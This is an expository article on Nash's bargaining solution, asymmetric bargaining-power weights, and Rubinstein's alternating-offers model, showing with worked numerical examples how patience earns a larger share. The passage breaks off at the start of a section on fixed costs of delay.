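# Unequal bargaining power in Nash bargaining, and how patience earns a larger share

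## What is being divided, and how does Nash's solution divide it?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies people who can gain by agreeing but who want different agreements. A buyer and a seller both want to trade but disagree over the price, and much the same is true of a union and an employer negotiating wages. Economists long attributed the terms of such deals to "bargaining ability", a vague notion that did not determine the outcome, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). In 1950 the mathematician John Nash gave the problem an exact answer, under which two sides in equal positions gain equally. Much of the later work concerns sides in unequal positions, particularly when one side can wait more easily than the other.

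### A sale

Suppose a seller owns a good that is worth 40 to her, and a buyer would pay up to 100 for it. At any price between 40 and 100, both gain from the sale. The seller gains the price minus 40 and the buyer gains 100 minus the price, so the two gains always add up to 60. This 60 is the surplus, the total the two parties gain compared with not agreeing, and the price determines only how much of it each gets.

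If they never agree, the seller keeps her good, the buyer keeps his money, and neither gains anything, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). A change in the value of what either of them would keep without a deal moves the price, even if their skill and patience stay the same. If the good were worth 50 to the seller instead of 40, the surplus would shrink to 50, and an equal split would put the price at 75 rather than 70. She would get more money but still half of the surplus.

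In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash worked with utility rather than money. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers, so that the utility of a gamble is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers therefore reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as their tastes. They have no natural unit or zero. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 2, or adding 10 to each, describes the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. One person's 5 therefore cannot be compared with another person's 5. The simplest assumption for now is that both parties to the sale are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payout. Money gained can then serve as utility.

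Each possible agreement can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the seller's gain on one axis and the buyer's on the other. The prices from 40 to 100 form a straight line from (0, 60) to (60, 0). Lotteries between those agreements and disagreement fill in the triangle beneath it, which is the feasible set. Nash assumed that the feasible set is bounded, includes its own edge and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Lotteries make convexity a reasonable assumption. For example, if the parties tossed a coin to choose between prices of 50 and 90, each would expect to gain 30, the same as if they agreed on a price of 70.

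### Nash's rule and its four axioms

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. In the sale, the product is (price − 40) × (100 − price). A price of 60 gives 20 × 40 = 800, and so does a price of 80. A price of 70 gives 30 × 30 = 900, and no other price gives more, because the product equals 900 minus the square of the difference between the price and 70. The parties trade at 70 and gain 30 each.

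Nothing so far explains why anyone should care about a product. Nash's reason was indirect. He wrote down conditions that any sensible solution ought to meet and proved that only this rule meets them all. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, his lecture slides for a course at the University of Toronto, gives the now standard list of four:

- Efficiency. The parties never settle on an agreement when another one would make both of them better off.
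- Symmetry. If the feasible set looks the same after the two parties swap places, and their disagreement payoffs are equal, then they gain equally.
- Independence of scale. Rewriting one party's utility in other units changes the numbers but leaves the agreement as it was.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some of the possible agreements drop out, but the one the parties would have chosen remains (and the disagreement point stays put), they still choose it.

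Nash numbered only three of these as assumptions about the solution. Independence of scale came from his treatment of utility functions, which he fixed only up to multiplication by a positive number.

The proof starts by choosing units of utility so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities adding up to more than 2. If one did, the line segment from (1, 1) to that point would lie inside the convex feasible set, and close to (1, 1) it would pass through points whose product is above 1, which is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two parties and has one side on the line where their utilities add up to 2. If the feasible set were the whole square, efficiency and symmetry would make (1, 1) the solution.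 The actual feasible set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives its solution is also (1, 1). By independence of scale, the result also holds in the original units.

The sale needs only the symmetry and efficiency axioms, because its triangle is already symmetrical. Symmetry makes the gains equal and efficiency makes them add up to 60, so the price is 70. Usher (2010), in *Three Papers on Bargaining*, holds that the symmetry axiom alone requires the fifty-fifty split of money. That is a slight overstatement, since a deal in which each side took 10 and the other 40 went to waste would also be symmetrical. But he is right that the theorem extends equal division from money to utility without justifying equal division in the first place, so a bargainer who rejects the symmetry axiom can reject the resulting shares. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality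 and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that a condition of individual rationality can replace the efficiency axiom without changing the solution. Under this condition, agreement must leave each party better off than disagreement.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack can at first only barter. Under the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. This doesn't mean that Bill did better, because the two gains are on different scales, and doubling Jack's numbers would not change the bargain. If the two share a currency and the numbers stand for sums of money, the gains can be compared and the solution changes. The best trade is then for Bill to give up only the book for the pen, the toy and the knife, which creates a surplus of 18, all of it in Bill's hands.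 He pays Jack 9, so each has the same money profit.

Even with money, the Nash solution gives equal shares only if the parties have the same attitude to risk. Suppose the seller in the sale is risk-averse and her utility is the square root of her gain, while the buyer remains risk-neutral. The product is then largest when she gains 20 and he gains 40, so the price falls to 60. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, does the same calculation for a country negotiating to join the European Union. The tariff it may keep drops from one half to one third when its payoff takes the square-root form, and he notes that a party's Nash payoff rises in general as the opponent becomes more risk-averse. The parties can therefore receive unequal sums of money even when the symmetry axiom holds.

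Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of the four axioms. Nash defended it by arguing that two people who would settle on a certain bargain out of a large set should be willing to promise in advance not to consider some of the others. The objection is that the outcomes a party could have had can matter even if nobody chooses them. Suppose a law forbids any price above 75. The old price of 70 is still legal, so under Nash's axiom it doesn't change. But the most the seller could gain has dropped from 60 to 35, while the most the buyer could gain is still 60. A rival rule from Kalai and Smorodinsky, which Kıbrıs also covers, divides the gains in proportion to these maximums and would lower the price to about 62.

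The symmetry axiom can be read as a requirement of fairness or as a description of evenly matched bargainers. Usher takes the Nash solution as an account of what bargainers would think fair. Nash did write of "fair bargains", but he explained the axiom as an expression of "equality of bargaining skill". Binmore and colleagues, following him, set questions of justice aside and ask what rational bargainers will in fact agree on. An unequal split is unfair on the first reading, but on the second it may simply mean that the bargainers were not evenly matched, and one can then ask how they differed. The argument that patience earns a larger share belongs to the second reading.

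### The price of waiting

Nash's model leaves out time. It describes a bargaining problem by a feasible set and a disagreement point, and the solution selects an agreement from these alone. Yet delay is a large part of why real bargainers give way. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes the sale of a house that is worth £50,000 to its owner, Aruna, and £70,000 to the buyer, Mohan. If neither lost anything by haggling, she could go on demanding £69,000 and he could go on offering £51,000 for ever. If they are equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to settle at about £60,000, which is also the price given by Nash's solution. If Mohan needs a home desperately and Aruna is in no hurry, Muthoo expects a price near £69,000.

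To turn this into mathematics one needs a measure of impatience, and there are two in common use. The discount factor is what a payoff one round of bargaining later is worth now, as a fraction between 0 and 1. If a party would just as soon have 90 today as 100 in the next round, the factor is 0.9. The discount rate is the speed at which delayed payoffs lose value, for instance 0.10 a year. The link between them is

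discount factor = e^(−rate × delay)

where e is about 2.718 and the delay is the time between one round and the next.

| Discount rate per year | Factor, rounds a year apart | Factor, rounds a month apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.996 |
| 0.10 | 0.905 | 0.992 |
| 0.50 | 0.607 | 0.959 |

A person's discount factor depends on both their discount rate and how long a round lasts. With monthly rounds, even the very impatient party in the bottom row has a factor close to 1. As rounds get shorter, every factor approaches 1, but the rates do not change.

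A patient party has a high discount factor and a low discount rate, and even specialists sometimes confuse the two. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (Bayati, Borgs and colleagues, 2018) correctly states that a patient agent should get more than half when trading with an impatient one. But it adds that in the alternating-offers game, where two players take turns proposing a split until one accepts, "the node with a smaller discount factor earns more". That is true of the discount rate but not of the discount factor. Binmore and colleagues show that a player whose factor falls gets a smaller share in this game. The lecture notes for MIT's game theory course *6.972* (2005) make a milder error, calling the players' δ1 and δ2 "discount rates" although the formulas use them as factors. A reader who sees a claim that a lower δ helped someone may therefore need to check whether the author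 meant the factor or the rate.

### Threats and the last round

When bargaining takes place over time, players can make threats, and the theory must distinguish serious threats from empty ones. Game theory usually starts with Nash equilibrium (a separate idea from the Nash solution), in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. This is too weak for bargaining because it doesn't rule out empty threats.

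Now the sale has two rounds. The seller names a price, and if the buyer refuses, he names one in the second round. If she refuses that, the deal is dead and neither gains anything. The buyer's discount factor is 0.9. The seller announces that in the second round she will turn down any price that gives her a gain of less than 50. If the buyer believes her, he can gain at most 10 by waiting, which is worth 9 to him now, so he accepts a price of 91 in the first round. Each strategy is a best reply to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because if the buyer offered her a gain of 1 in the second round, she would do better to take it than to get nothing. Binmore and colleagues point out that the opponent can dismiss such threats as "mere bombast".

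A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules them out. It consists of strategies that are best replies to each other at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when both players follow those strategies. In a game with a last round, we can find it by working backwards. In the second and last round, the seller will accept any gain, however small, so the buyer can take almost all of the 60. That is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 to him in the first round. The seller therefore offers him 54 in the first round and keeps 6, and they trade at a price of 46. With a discount factor of 0.5, the buyer would accept 30, and the price would be 70.

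The buyer's patience helps him here, but so does making the last offer, and the seller's patience makes no difference because she gains nothing by waiting. A two-round game is therefore too lopsided to show the effect of patience alone. Nash's axioms can't show it either as long as they include symmetry. Kıbrıs notes that without symmetry, the other three axioms lead to a family of rules in which each party has its own bargaining-power weight, but they don't determine the weights. This leaves open what could justify an unequal split of the 60, and whether patience produces one when real people bargain.

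## How do bargaining-power weights produce unequal shares?

Without the symmetry axiom, Nash's other axioms still lead to a product of gains, but each gain can now have its own exponent. The generalised Nash solution, or asymmetric Nash solution, is the agreement that maximises

(u1 − d1)^α × (u2 − d2)^(1−α)

where u1 and u2 are the two parties' utilities from the agreement, d1 and d2 are their utilities if they never agree, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The exponent α is party 1's bargaining-power weight, and 1 − α is party 2's. If α is one half, the solution is the same as Nash's.

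### The rule for money

In the sale, the good is worth 40 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, both are risk-neutral, and Nash's solution gives a price of 70. If the seller's weight is 2/3, the price must instead maximise her gain to the power 2/3 times the buyer's gain to the power 1/3. Cubing this product doesn't change which price is best, so the best price also maximises the square of her gain times his. This equals 30² × 30 = 27,000 at a price of 70, 40² × 20 = 32,000 at 80, and 50² × 10 = 25,000 at 90. The best price is 80, which gives the seller 40 of the total gain of 60.

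The same holds for any surplus S. If party 1 gains g, party 2 gains S − g, and the logarithm of the product is α ln g + (1 − α) ln(S − g). This peaks where its slope is zero:

α/g = (1 − α)/(S − g), which gives g = αS

When utility is money, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus its weight times the surplus. If the seller has a disagreement payoff of 40 and a weight of 2/3, and the surplus is 60, the seller gets 40 + 2/3 × 60 = 80.

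*Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (Kryskowski and Kryskowski, 2020) uses this rule to work out what a manufacturer should pay a patent owner. Suppose a licensed product would earn a profit of 100, and that without a licence the owner could earn 10 elsewhere and the manufacturer 30. The surplus is 60. If the owner's weight is 0.4, she gets 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34. If she found an alternative worth 20 instead of 10, the surplus would be 50 and she would get 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 40. She would also get 40 if her alternative stayed at 10 and her weight rose to 0.5.

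Power is expressed as an exponent because multiplying the seller's gain by a constant, such as 2, would double the product at every price and leave the best price unchanged. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) gives a short derivation of the exponents. If the units of utility can't affect the agreement, only proportional changes in the gains can matter. The remaining axioms then imply that one compares two agreements by adding up the changes in the logarithms of the gains, each multiplied by a fixed weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, a 1 per cent rise in the seller's gain makes up for a 2 per cent fall in the buyer's. At a price of 80, raising the price by 0.40 would cause these changes, so there is no reason to move it.

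### When the weight is not the share

The money rule fails if one party's utility is not proportional to money. Suppose that party 1 is risk-averse and gets utility √x from a fraction x of the money, while party 2's utility is simply the remaining fraction, 1 − x. The product to maximise is x^(α/2) × (1 − x)^(1−α), and the solution is

x = α/(2 − α)

The seller's weight of 2/3 now gives her (2/3)/(4/3), or half, of the money, so the price would fall from 80 back to 70. The square root halves the exponent on her money from 2/3 to 1/3, the same as the buyer's, so the two money gains count equally. She would need a weight of 4/5 to get two thirds of the money.

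The risk-averse seller gets less because she is less willing to risk a breakdown in the talks. Suppose the weights are equal and the price under discussion is 70, so that each side would gain 30. Each is considering holding out for a gain of 31, at some risk that the deal collapses. The risk-neutral buyer will accept a risk of up to 1 − 30/31, or about 3.2 per cent. The seller, whose utility is the square root of her gain, will accept only up to 1 − √30/√31, or about 1.6 per cent. She has more reason to give way, so the price falls to 60, the Nash price for a seller with this utility. At that price, both would accept a risk of about 2.4 per cent to gain 1 more.

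Risk aversion does not always lower a bargainer's share. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that earlier results, which concerned bargaining over riskless outcomes, can fail if agreements may be gambles. One reason is that a party who might end up worse off than with no deal needs compensation for taking the gamble, and a more risk-averse party needs more. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* reports that risk aversion can also raise a bargainer's payoff when players take turns making offers, even if both know everything about the game.

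A party's share of the gains can also differ from its weight when the parties can't pass money to each other. Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, consider two firms that sell the same product and agree on how much each will produce. In their example, customers buy 20 − p units at price p, and each unit costs firm 1 nothing to make and costs firm 2 10. Firm 1 could earn 100 as a monopolist and firm 2 only 25. If competition law rules out payments between them, firm 2 can earn a profit only by making goods that firm 1 could make more cheaply, so each extra unit of profit for firm 2 reduces firm 1's profit by more than one unit. If both would earn nothing without an agreement, equal weights give firm 1 a profit of about 42 and firm 2 about 12. Even with a weight of 2/3, twice firm 1's, firm 2 earns only about 16 against firm 1's 27.

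### What remains without symmetry

Exponents on the gains first appeared in work on a different problem. In *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, Harsanyi and Selten (1972) studied bargainers who are unsure of each other's payoffs. A seller might, for example, assign a probability of 0.6 to the buyer valuing the good highly and 0.4 to his not doing so. The theory treats these as two types of buyer, each with its own gain. They proved that the solution satisfying their axioms maximises a generalised Nash product.

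The natural exponent for a type is its probability. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which extends their definition to more than two players, gives a reason. Relabelling one type as two identical types should not change the agreement. If the type with probability 0.6 becomes two types with probability 0.3 each, the product stays the same, because g^0.3 × g^0.3 = g^0.6. This exponent measures how likely a type is, not how hard anyone bargains.

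Harsanyi and Selten gave the first axioms for the asymmetric solution, and Kalai gave much simpler ones, according to *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012). *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) describes every solution that satisfies all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. As Qin and colleagues explain the result, if two bargainers whose utility is money would split a pie of size 1 into α and 1 − α, the remaining axioms determine the solution to every other bargaining problem with a convex feasible set.

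The proof follows Nash's, except that utilities are rescaled so that the agreement with the largest generalised product is at (α, 1 − α) instead of (1, 1). The feasible set then fits inside the triangle that represents the pie. By assumption, the bargainers choose (α, 1 − α) from that triangle, and the remaining steps are unchanged.

The axioms limit α only by requiring that each side gain something, so a suitable weight can produce any price strictly between 40 and 100 in the sale. Anbarci and Sun conclude that the theorems of Harsanyi and Selten and of Kalai simply describe all efficient solutions that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. This is true of a single bargain but not in general, because the same weight must apply to every bargain. Under the law against prices above 75, a seller with a weight of 2/3 gets 75 instead of 80, while one with a weight of 1/2 still gets 70. The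 Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also efficient and leaves both sides better off, but the law lowers its price from 70 to about 62, and no fixed weight produces that change.

Kalai also found a way to get unequal weights out of a perfectly symmetrical solution. Imagine p copies of party 1 and q copies of party 2, all of whom must agree, with every copy receiving the same payoff as the original. Nash's symmetrical solution for these p + q people maximises the product of all their gains, in which party 1's gain appears p times and party 2's appears q times:

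(u1 − d1)^p × (u2 − d2)^q

Taking the (p + q)th root doesn't change which agreement is best, and it turns the exponents into p/(p + q) and q/(p + q). Two copies of the seller facing one buyer therefore settle on a price of 80, as does one seller with a weight of 2/3. Vazirani's *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) calls the numbers of copies the players' "clout". Whole numbers of copies can only give weights that are fractions, such as 7/10. Other weights require a limit of such cases, as *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989) notes.

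The argument shows that weights are consistent with equal treatment of individuals if one side counts as more individuals, but it does not explain why a lone seller should count as two. It also points to a weakness in Nash's solution, since a party might do better by sending two representatives and pretending they are independent. According to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), Kalai's version of copying protects the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule from this trick but is too restrictive, and the protection disappears if the representatives can divide their side's payoff as they like. In the sale, if two copies of the seller each receive the seller's whole gain, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still gives a price of 70. If they have to share it, the surplus of 60 is split among three claimants with equal maximums, so each gets 20 and the price is 80.

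Anbarci and Sun suggest that a weight can also be thought of as the chance of dictating the terms. Suppose the seller would dictate with probability 2/3 and the buyer with probability 1/3. On average she would gain 2/3 × 60 = 40, and he would gain 20. If the agreement must be at least as good as this lottery for both of them, the price has to be 80. Anbarci and Sun prove that this condition, together with independence of irrelevant alternatives, gives the generalised Nash solution with those probabilities as the weights. Unlike Kalai's axioms, theirs identify a single α, but only because one of them already includes the probability of dictating.

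### Weights in newer theories

Recent work has used weights that are not fixed for each party. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, keeps a form of symmetry but weakens the independence axiom so that it applies only if the parties' largest possible gains are equal in both the original problem and the smaller one. The resulting rules express each party's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain and choose weights separately for each possible agreement.

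Nakamura describes this as an arbitrator consulting experts. Each expert dislikes inequality and scores an agreement by the weights that make it look worst, allowing for how plausible the expert finds those weights. The arbitrator is optimistic and adopts the highest score. A single expert who considers only equal weights gives Nash's solution, and a single expert who finds all weights equally plausible gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. In the sale, a price of 80 gives the seller two thirds of her maximum and the buyer one third of his, so the second expert puts all the weight on the buyer and scores the price at 1/3. At 60, all the weight goes to the seller. The best score is 1/2, at a price of 70. Because the weight goes to whoever is doing worse under a given agreement, it cannot represent a lasting advantage such as skill or patience.

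Nakada and Nakamura study cases where bargaining power is too uncertain to be represented by a single weight. One of their rules rejects an agreement only if some alternative is better under every weight being considered. If the seller's weight is known only to lie between 1/2 and 2/3, the rule allows every price from 70 to 80.

Weights can also be added to rules other than Nash's. *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* attached a single weight to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, does something similar for the relative utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the parties' gains, each measured as a fraction of its maximum. Peitler objects that a rational arbitrator couldn't choose Nash's solution. If an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, Nash's solution calls for tossing a coin, but someone who maximises expected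 utility can never strictly prefer a lottery to both of its outcomes.

Dropping symmetry is not enough to derive the weighted version. A rule that breaks every tie in favour of party 1 satisfies all the other axioms, so Peitler adds a continuity axiom to exclude it and an independence axiom to exclude another counterexample. Weights also have a very different effect under this rule. In the sale, the two fractions add up to 1 at every price, so all prices tie when the weights are equal. If the seller's weight is above one half, the best price is 100 and she takes the whole surplus. A seller's weight of 2/3 therefore gives a price of 100 under this rule and 80 under the other, so we can't infer the price from her bargaining power without knowing which rule applies.

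### One price, several explanations

The main objection to bargaining-power weights is that they describe an unequal split without explaining it. Suppose that an outsider sees the good sell for 80 and knows that the buyer valued it at 100. If the seller's alternative was to keep something worth 40 to her, her weight must have been 2/3. But perhaps another buyer had offered her 60. The surplus was then only 40, and equal weights give 60 + 20 = 80. In general, the price fixes only a combination of weight and fallback:

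| Seller's fallback | Surplus | Seller's weight if the price is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2/3 |
| 50 | 50 | 3/5 |
| 60 | 40 | 1/2 |
| 70 | 30 | 1/3 |

The same price could come from a strong bargainer with a poor alternative or from a weak bargainer with a good one. The buyer's risk aversion could also produce it. If the seller's fallback is 40, the weights are equal, and the buyer's utility is the square root of his gain, the buyer gets a third of the surplus and the price is again 80.

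Observing more than one bargain can help. If the buyer's value rises to 130, the seller with a weight of 2/3 and a fallback of 40 gets 100, while the seller with equal weight and a fallback of 60 gets 95. Such variation lets economists estimate weights from market data. It doesn't distinguish a weight of 2/3 from equal weights with a buyer who has square-root utility, since that explanation also predicts 100. Having the two bargain over chances of winning fixed prizes could distinguish them. Expected utility is proportional to the chance of winning, whatever a person's attitude to risk, so two bargainers with equal weights would split the chances equally. All of these tests assume that the weight stays the same from one bargain to the next. If it can change each time, the theory is compatible with any series of efficient prices.

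In American patent cases, courts can set a royalty by imagining the negotiation the two sides would have held when the infringement began. Some judges have rejected calculations based on Nash's solution because the experts did not tie them to the facts of the case. Kryskowski and Kryskowski point out that it has been common to give each side a weight of one half. They propose instead building the weight from how each side sees its own strength and the other's, using facts such as the number of competing licensees or the years left on the patent.

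Their method brings in the facts, but it risks counting some of them twice. They argue that a patent owner with many potential licensees is stronger because she can walk away, but her disagreement payoff already reflects that. In one of their formulas, a party's weight is its share of the two sides' combined disagreement payoffs. Suppose a deal would produce a total profit of 100, and without one the owner could earn 30 and the manufacturer 10. Equal weights give the owner 60. The formula gives her a weight of 3/4 and a payoff of 75, because her better alternative raises both her starting point and her share of the remaining profit.

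One attempt to explain the weights, *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024), relates them to how large a proportional change in utility has to be before each party notices it. In Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*, the players work out a set of possible weights in a first stage of the game, but they do so from bargaining powers they already have, which are left unexplained.

Defenders of the weights reply that Nash's two ingredients, the feasible set and the disagreement point, leave out things that affect negotiations. A passage that Kryskowski and Kryskowski quote lists tactics, the negotiating procedure, what each side knows and how heavily each discounts the future. These factors can vary without changing what the parties could achieve together or what they would have without a deal. Insisting on equal weights would mean assuming that they never matter. Qin and colleagues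 add that leaving the weights open is useful in applied work if bargaining power may differ from case to case.

This is a good argument for allowing unequal weights, but it doesn't justify any particular number. The usual way to justify one is to model the bargaining procedure as a game and show that its equilibrium matches the generalised Nash solution, with weights that depend on features of the game, most famously the players' patience. The situation being studied must then have those features. Anbarci and Sun observe that economists studying job search adopted unequal weights largely because Binmore and colleagues had derived them from differences in discounting, but then used them in models where workers and firms all discount the future at the same rate. If patience were the only source of the weights in those models, the weights would have to be equal.

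## How does an exchange of offers turn patience into a larger share?

In the two-round sale the buyer did well partly because he made the last offer. If the talks have no last round, neither side has that advantage, and the two differ mainly in how much each loses by waiting. Rubinstein (1982) solved this alternating-offers game in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*.

Binmore and colleagues credit Ingolf Ståhl with studying alternating offers before Rubinstein, in work he began publishing in 1967. Ståhl worked backwards from a last round or, if the game had none, from a critical period in which one player would rather give in than continue, whatever might happen next. Rubinstein's game has no such period, so it needs another method.

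### The game and its equilibrium

In the sale, the seller names a price in round 1. If the buyer accepts it, they trade and the game ends. If he refuses, he names a price in round 2, and if she refuses that, she names one in round 3. The turns can go on forever, and players aren't bound by their refused offers. The only penalty for refusing is delay. Let δ1 be the seller's discount factor and δ2 the buyer's. The factors multiply over rounds, so a gain two rounds away is worth δ1² times as much to the seller as the same gain now. If they never agree, both get nothing. Each player knows all of this, including the other's discount factor.

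After two refusals it is the seller's turn again, and she faces the same choices as at the start. Osborne (2018), in the lecture *Microeconomic Theory II*, therefore looks first for an equilibrium in which each player always makes the same offer and always accepts anything at or above a fixed cutoff. The proposer has no reason to offer more than the cutoff, because the other player would accept the cutoff itself.

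Let x be the seller's share of the surplus when she proposes, and y her share when the buyer proposes. If the buyer refuses her offer, he can propose in the next round and keep 1 − y, which is worth δ2(1 − y) to him now. Her offer must leave him exactly that:

1 − x = δ2(1 − y)

The buyer, when he proposes, must likewise leave the seller what she would get by refusing and proposing in the next round:

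y = δ1x

Putting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = δ2 − δ1δ2x, and therefore

x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

Suppose the seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.8. Then x = 0.2/0.28, or 71.4 per cent, and y = 0.9x, or 64.3 per cent. If the seller proposes first, she gains 42.86 of the surplus of 60, at a price of 82.86. If the buyer proposes first, the seller gains 38.57, at a price of 78.57.

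Neither player can do better by departing from these strategies. If the seller asks for more than 82.86, the buyer refuses and offers 78.57 in the next round. Her gain of 38.57 would then be worth only 34.71 to her now, less than the 42.86 she gains by asking for 82.86. If she asks for less, she gains less. The buyer gains 17.14 by accepting her price. If he refuses, he gains 21.43 a round later, which is also worth 17.14 to him now. He is indifferent between the two, but in equilibrium he must accept. If he accepted only gains above 17.14, the seller would have no best offer, because she could always halve the extra amount and he would still accept.

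### Patience and the first move

The seller's 71.4 per cent share reflects two advantages, greater patience and making the first offer. Changing one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Seller's factor | Buyer's factor | Seller's share if she proposes first | Seller's share if the buyer proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 55.6% | 44.4% |
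| 0.8 | 0.9 | 35.7% | 28.6% |

When both discount factors are 0.9, the players differ only in who proposes first, and proposing first is worth about 5 percentage points. When the buyer's factor is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.9, it is worth about 7 points. Patience has a larger effect. If the seller's factor stays at 0.9 and the buyer's falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the seller's share rises by about 19 points if she proposes first and by about 17 if she responds. The advantage of patience is clearest when she responds, because she still gets 64.3 per cent in the weaker role.

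The first proposer gains because the other player must wait a round if he refuses. The 21.43 that the buyer would get in round 2 is worth 4.29 less to him in round 1, and a seller who proposes first keeps that 4.29. This advantage gets smaller as the time between offers shrinks, and in the limit the division depends only on the two players' discount rates.

### Why there is no other equilibrium

The derivation assumed that the players' strategies never change from round to round. Binmore and colleagues think this is hard to justify, because strategies also describe what the players believe about each other. Suppose a player's strategy is to offer an equal split, but the player has demanded 60 per cent in every round so far. If strategies never change, the opponent must still expect an equal split next time.

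Rubinstein proved that the equilibrium is unique even without this assumption, but his proof is difficult, as Rasmusen (2001) remarks in his reading notes. Shaked and Sutton (1984) give an easier proof in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which studies a firm that bargains with its workers but can, with some friction, switch to outsiders. They put bounds on the best and worst payoffs a player could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, then show that the two bounds are equal.

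Let m1 and M1 be the lowest and highest shares the seller could get in any such equilibrium when she proposes first. (Strictly, they are limits, since we don't yet know that any equilibrium reaches them.) Let m2 and M2 be the same for the buyer when he proposes first.

1. Suppose the seller proposes. If the buyer refuses, he becomes the proposer and gets at most M2, which is worth δ2M2 now. He therefore accepts any offer above δ2M2, and the seller can be sure of almost all the rest. So m1 ≥ 1 − δ2M2.
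2. Suppose the buyer proposes. By refusing, the seller can get at least m1 in the next round, worth δ1m1 now. The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so M2 ≤ 1 − δ1m1.
3. Putting the second result into the first gives m1 ≥ 1 − δ2(1 − δ1m1), which rearranges to m1 ≥ (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).
4. The same argument with best and worst exchanged gives M1 ≤ (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

The seller's worst equilibrium share is therefore at least as large as her best one, so the two are equal. She gets x in every equilibrium, and by the same reasoning the buyer's share when he proposes does not vary across equilibria.

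In the sale example, the lower and upper bounds on the seller's share when she proposes both converge to 71.4 per cent. The lower bound starts at 0. Steps 2 and 1 raise it to 20 per cent, a second pass raises it to 34.4, and a third to 44.8. The upper bound starts at 100 per cent and falls to 92 and then 86.2. Apart from 0, each of these bounds is also the seller's exact share in a version of the game with a last round. She gets 20, 34.4 or 44.8 per cent if there are two, four or six rounds, so that the buyer makes the last offer, and 100, 92 or 86.2 per cent if there are one, three or five. Binmore and colleagues describe a geometric method that also cuts the game off after a number of rounds and lets that number grow.

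Uniqueness also explains why the players agree immediately. The seller gains 42.86 in every equilibrium in which she proposes first. The buyer can be sure of 17.14, since he can always refuse and become the proposer. These gains add up to 60, the entire surplus if they trade in round 1. Any delay would reduce the value of the surplus, leaving at least one player with less than the argument guarantees.

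### How willingness to wait works when nobody waits

The players in this game settle in round 1, so neither loses anything to delay. Discount factors matter only because they determine what each player would do after a refusal. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, describe a more patient player as more willing to delay agreement for a better deal, so an opponent who recognises this makes a better offer at once.

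Unlike the empty threats of the two-round game, the buyer's threat to refuse is one he would gain by carrying out. If the seller opened at 90, the buyer would gain 10 by accepting, while refusing and then making his own offer is worth 17.14 to him. The seller can do the same calculation, so she doesn't need to take his word for it.

The seller's own patience raises her share even when she proposes first and has no offer to refuse. If her factor were 0.8 instead of 0.9, a buyer who turned her down could offer her a gain of 26.67 in round 2 instead of 38.57. He would keep 33.33, worth 26.67 to him in round 1, so she would have to leave him 26.67 at the start instead of 17.14. If her factor were 0, the formula would give her 1 − δ2, the same share as in the two-round game, where she also had nothing to gain by waiting.

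Patience earns a player a larger share only if he can follow a refusal with a counteroffer. In their lecture notes *Modeling Bargaining*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) change the rules so that only one player makes offers. If both players discount future payoffs and there is no last round, the player who makes the offers takes the whole pie, however impatient she is. The responder gains nothing by refusing except another offer from her. If he expected to get 10 in the next round and his discount factor were 0.8, he would accept anything above 8 now, so she would never need to offer him 10. The same reasoning rules out 8 and every other positive amount.

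Delay must also leave the players worse off. In another of their variants, one player makes all the offers and neither discounts, and every division of the pie is an equilibrium outcome. The responder can hold out for any share he expects, because waiting doesn't reduce its value. If players who don't discount instead take turns making offers for a known number of rounds, whoever makes the last offer gets everything.

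### Fixed costs of delay

With discounting, a player's loss from delay is proportional to what that player stands to gain. The loss could instead be a fixed sum per round, as when each side pays a lawyer for every meeting. Rubinstein analysed this case too and found a much more lopsided split.

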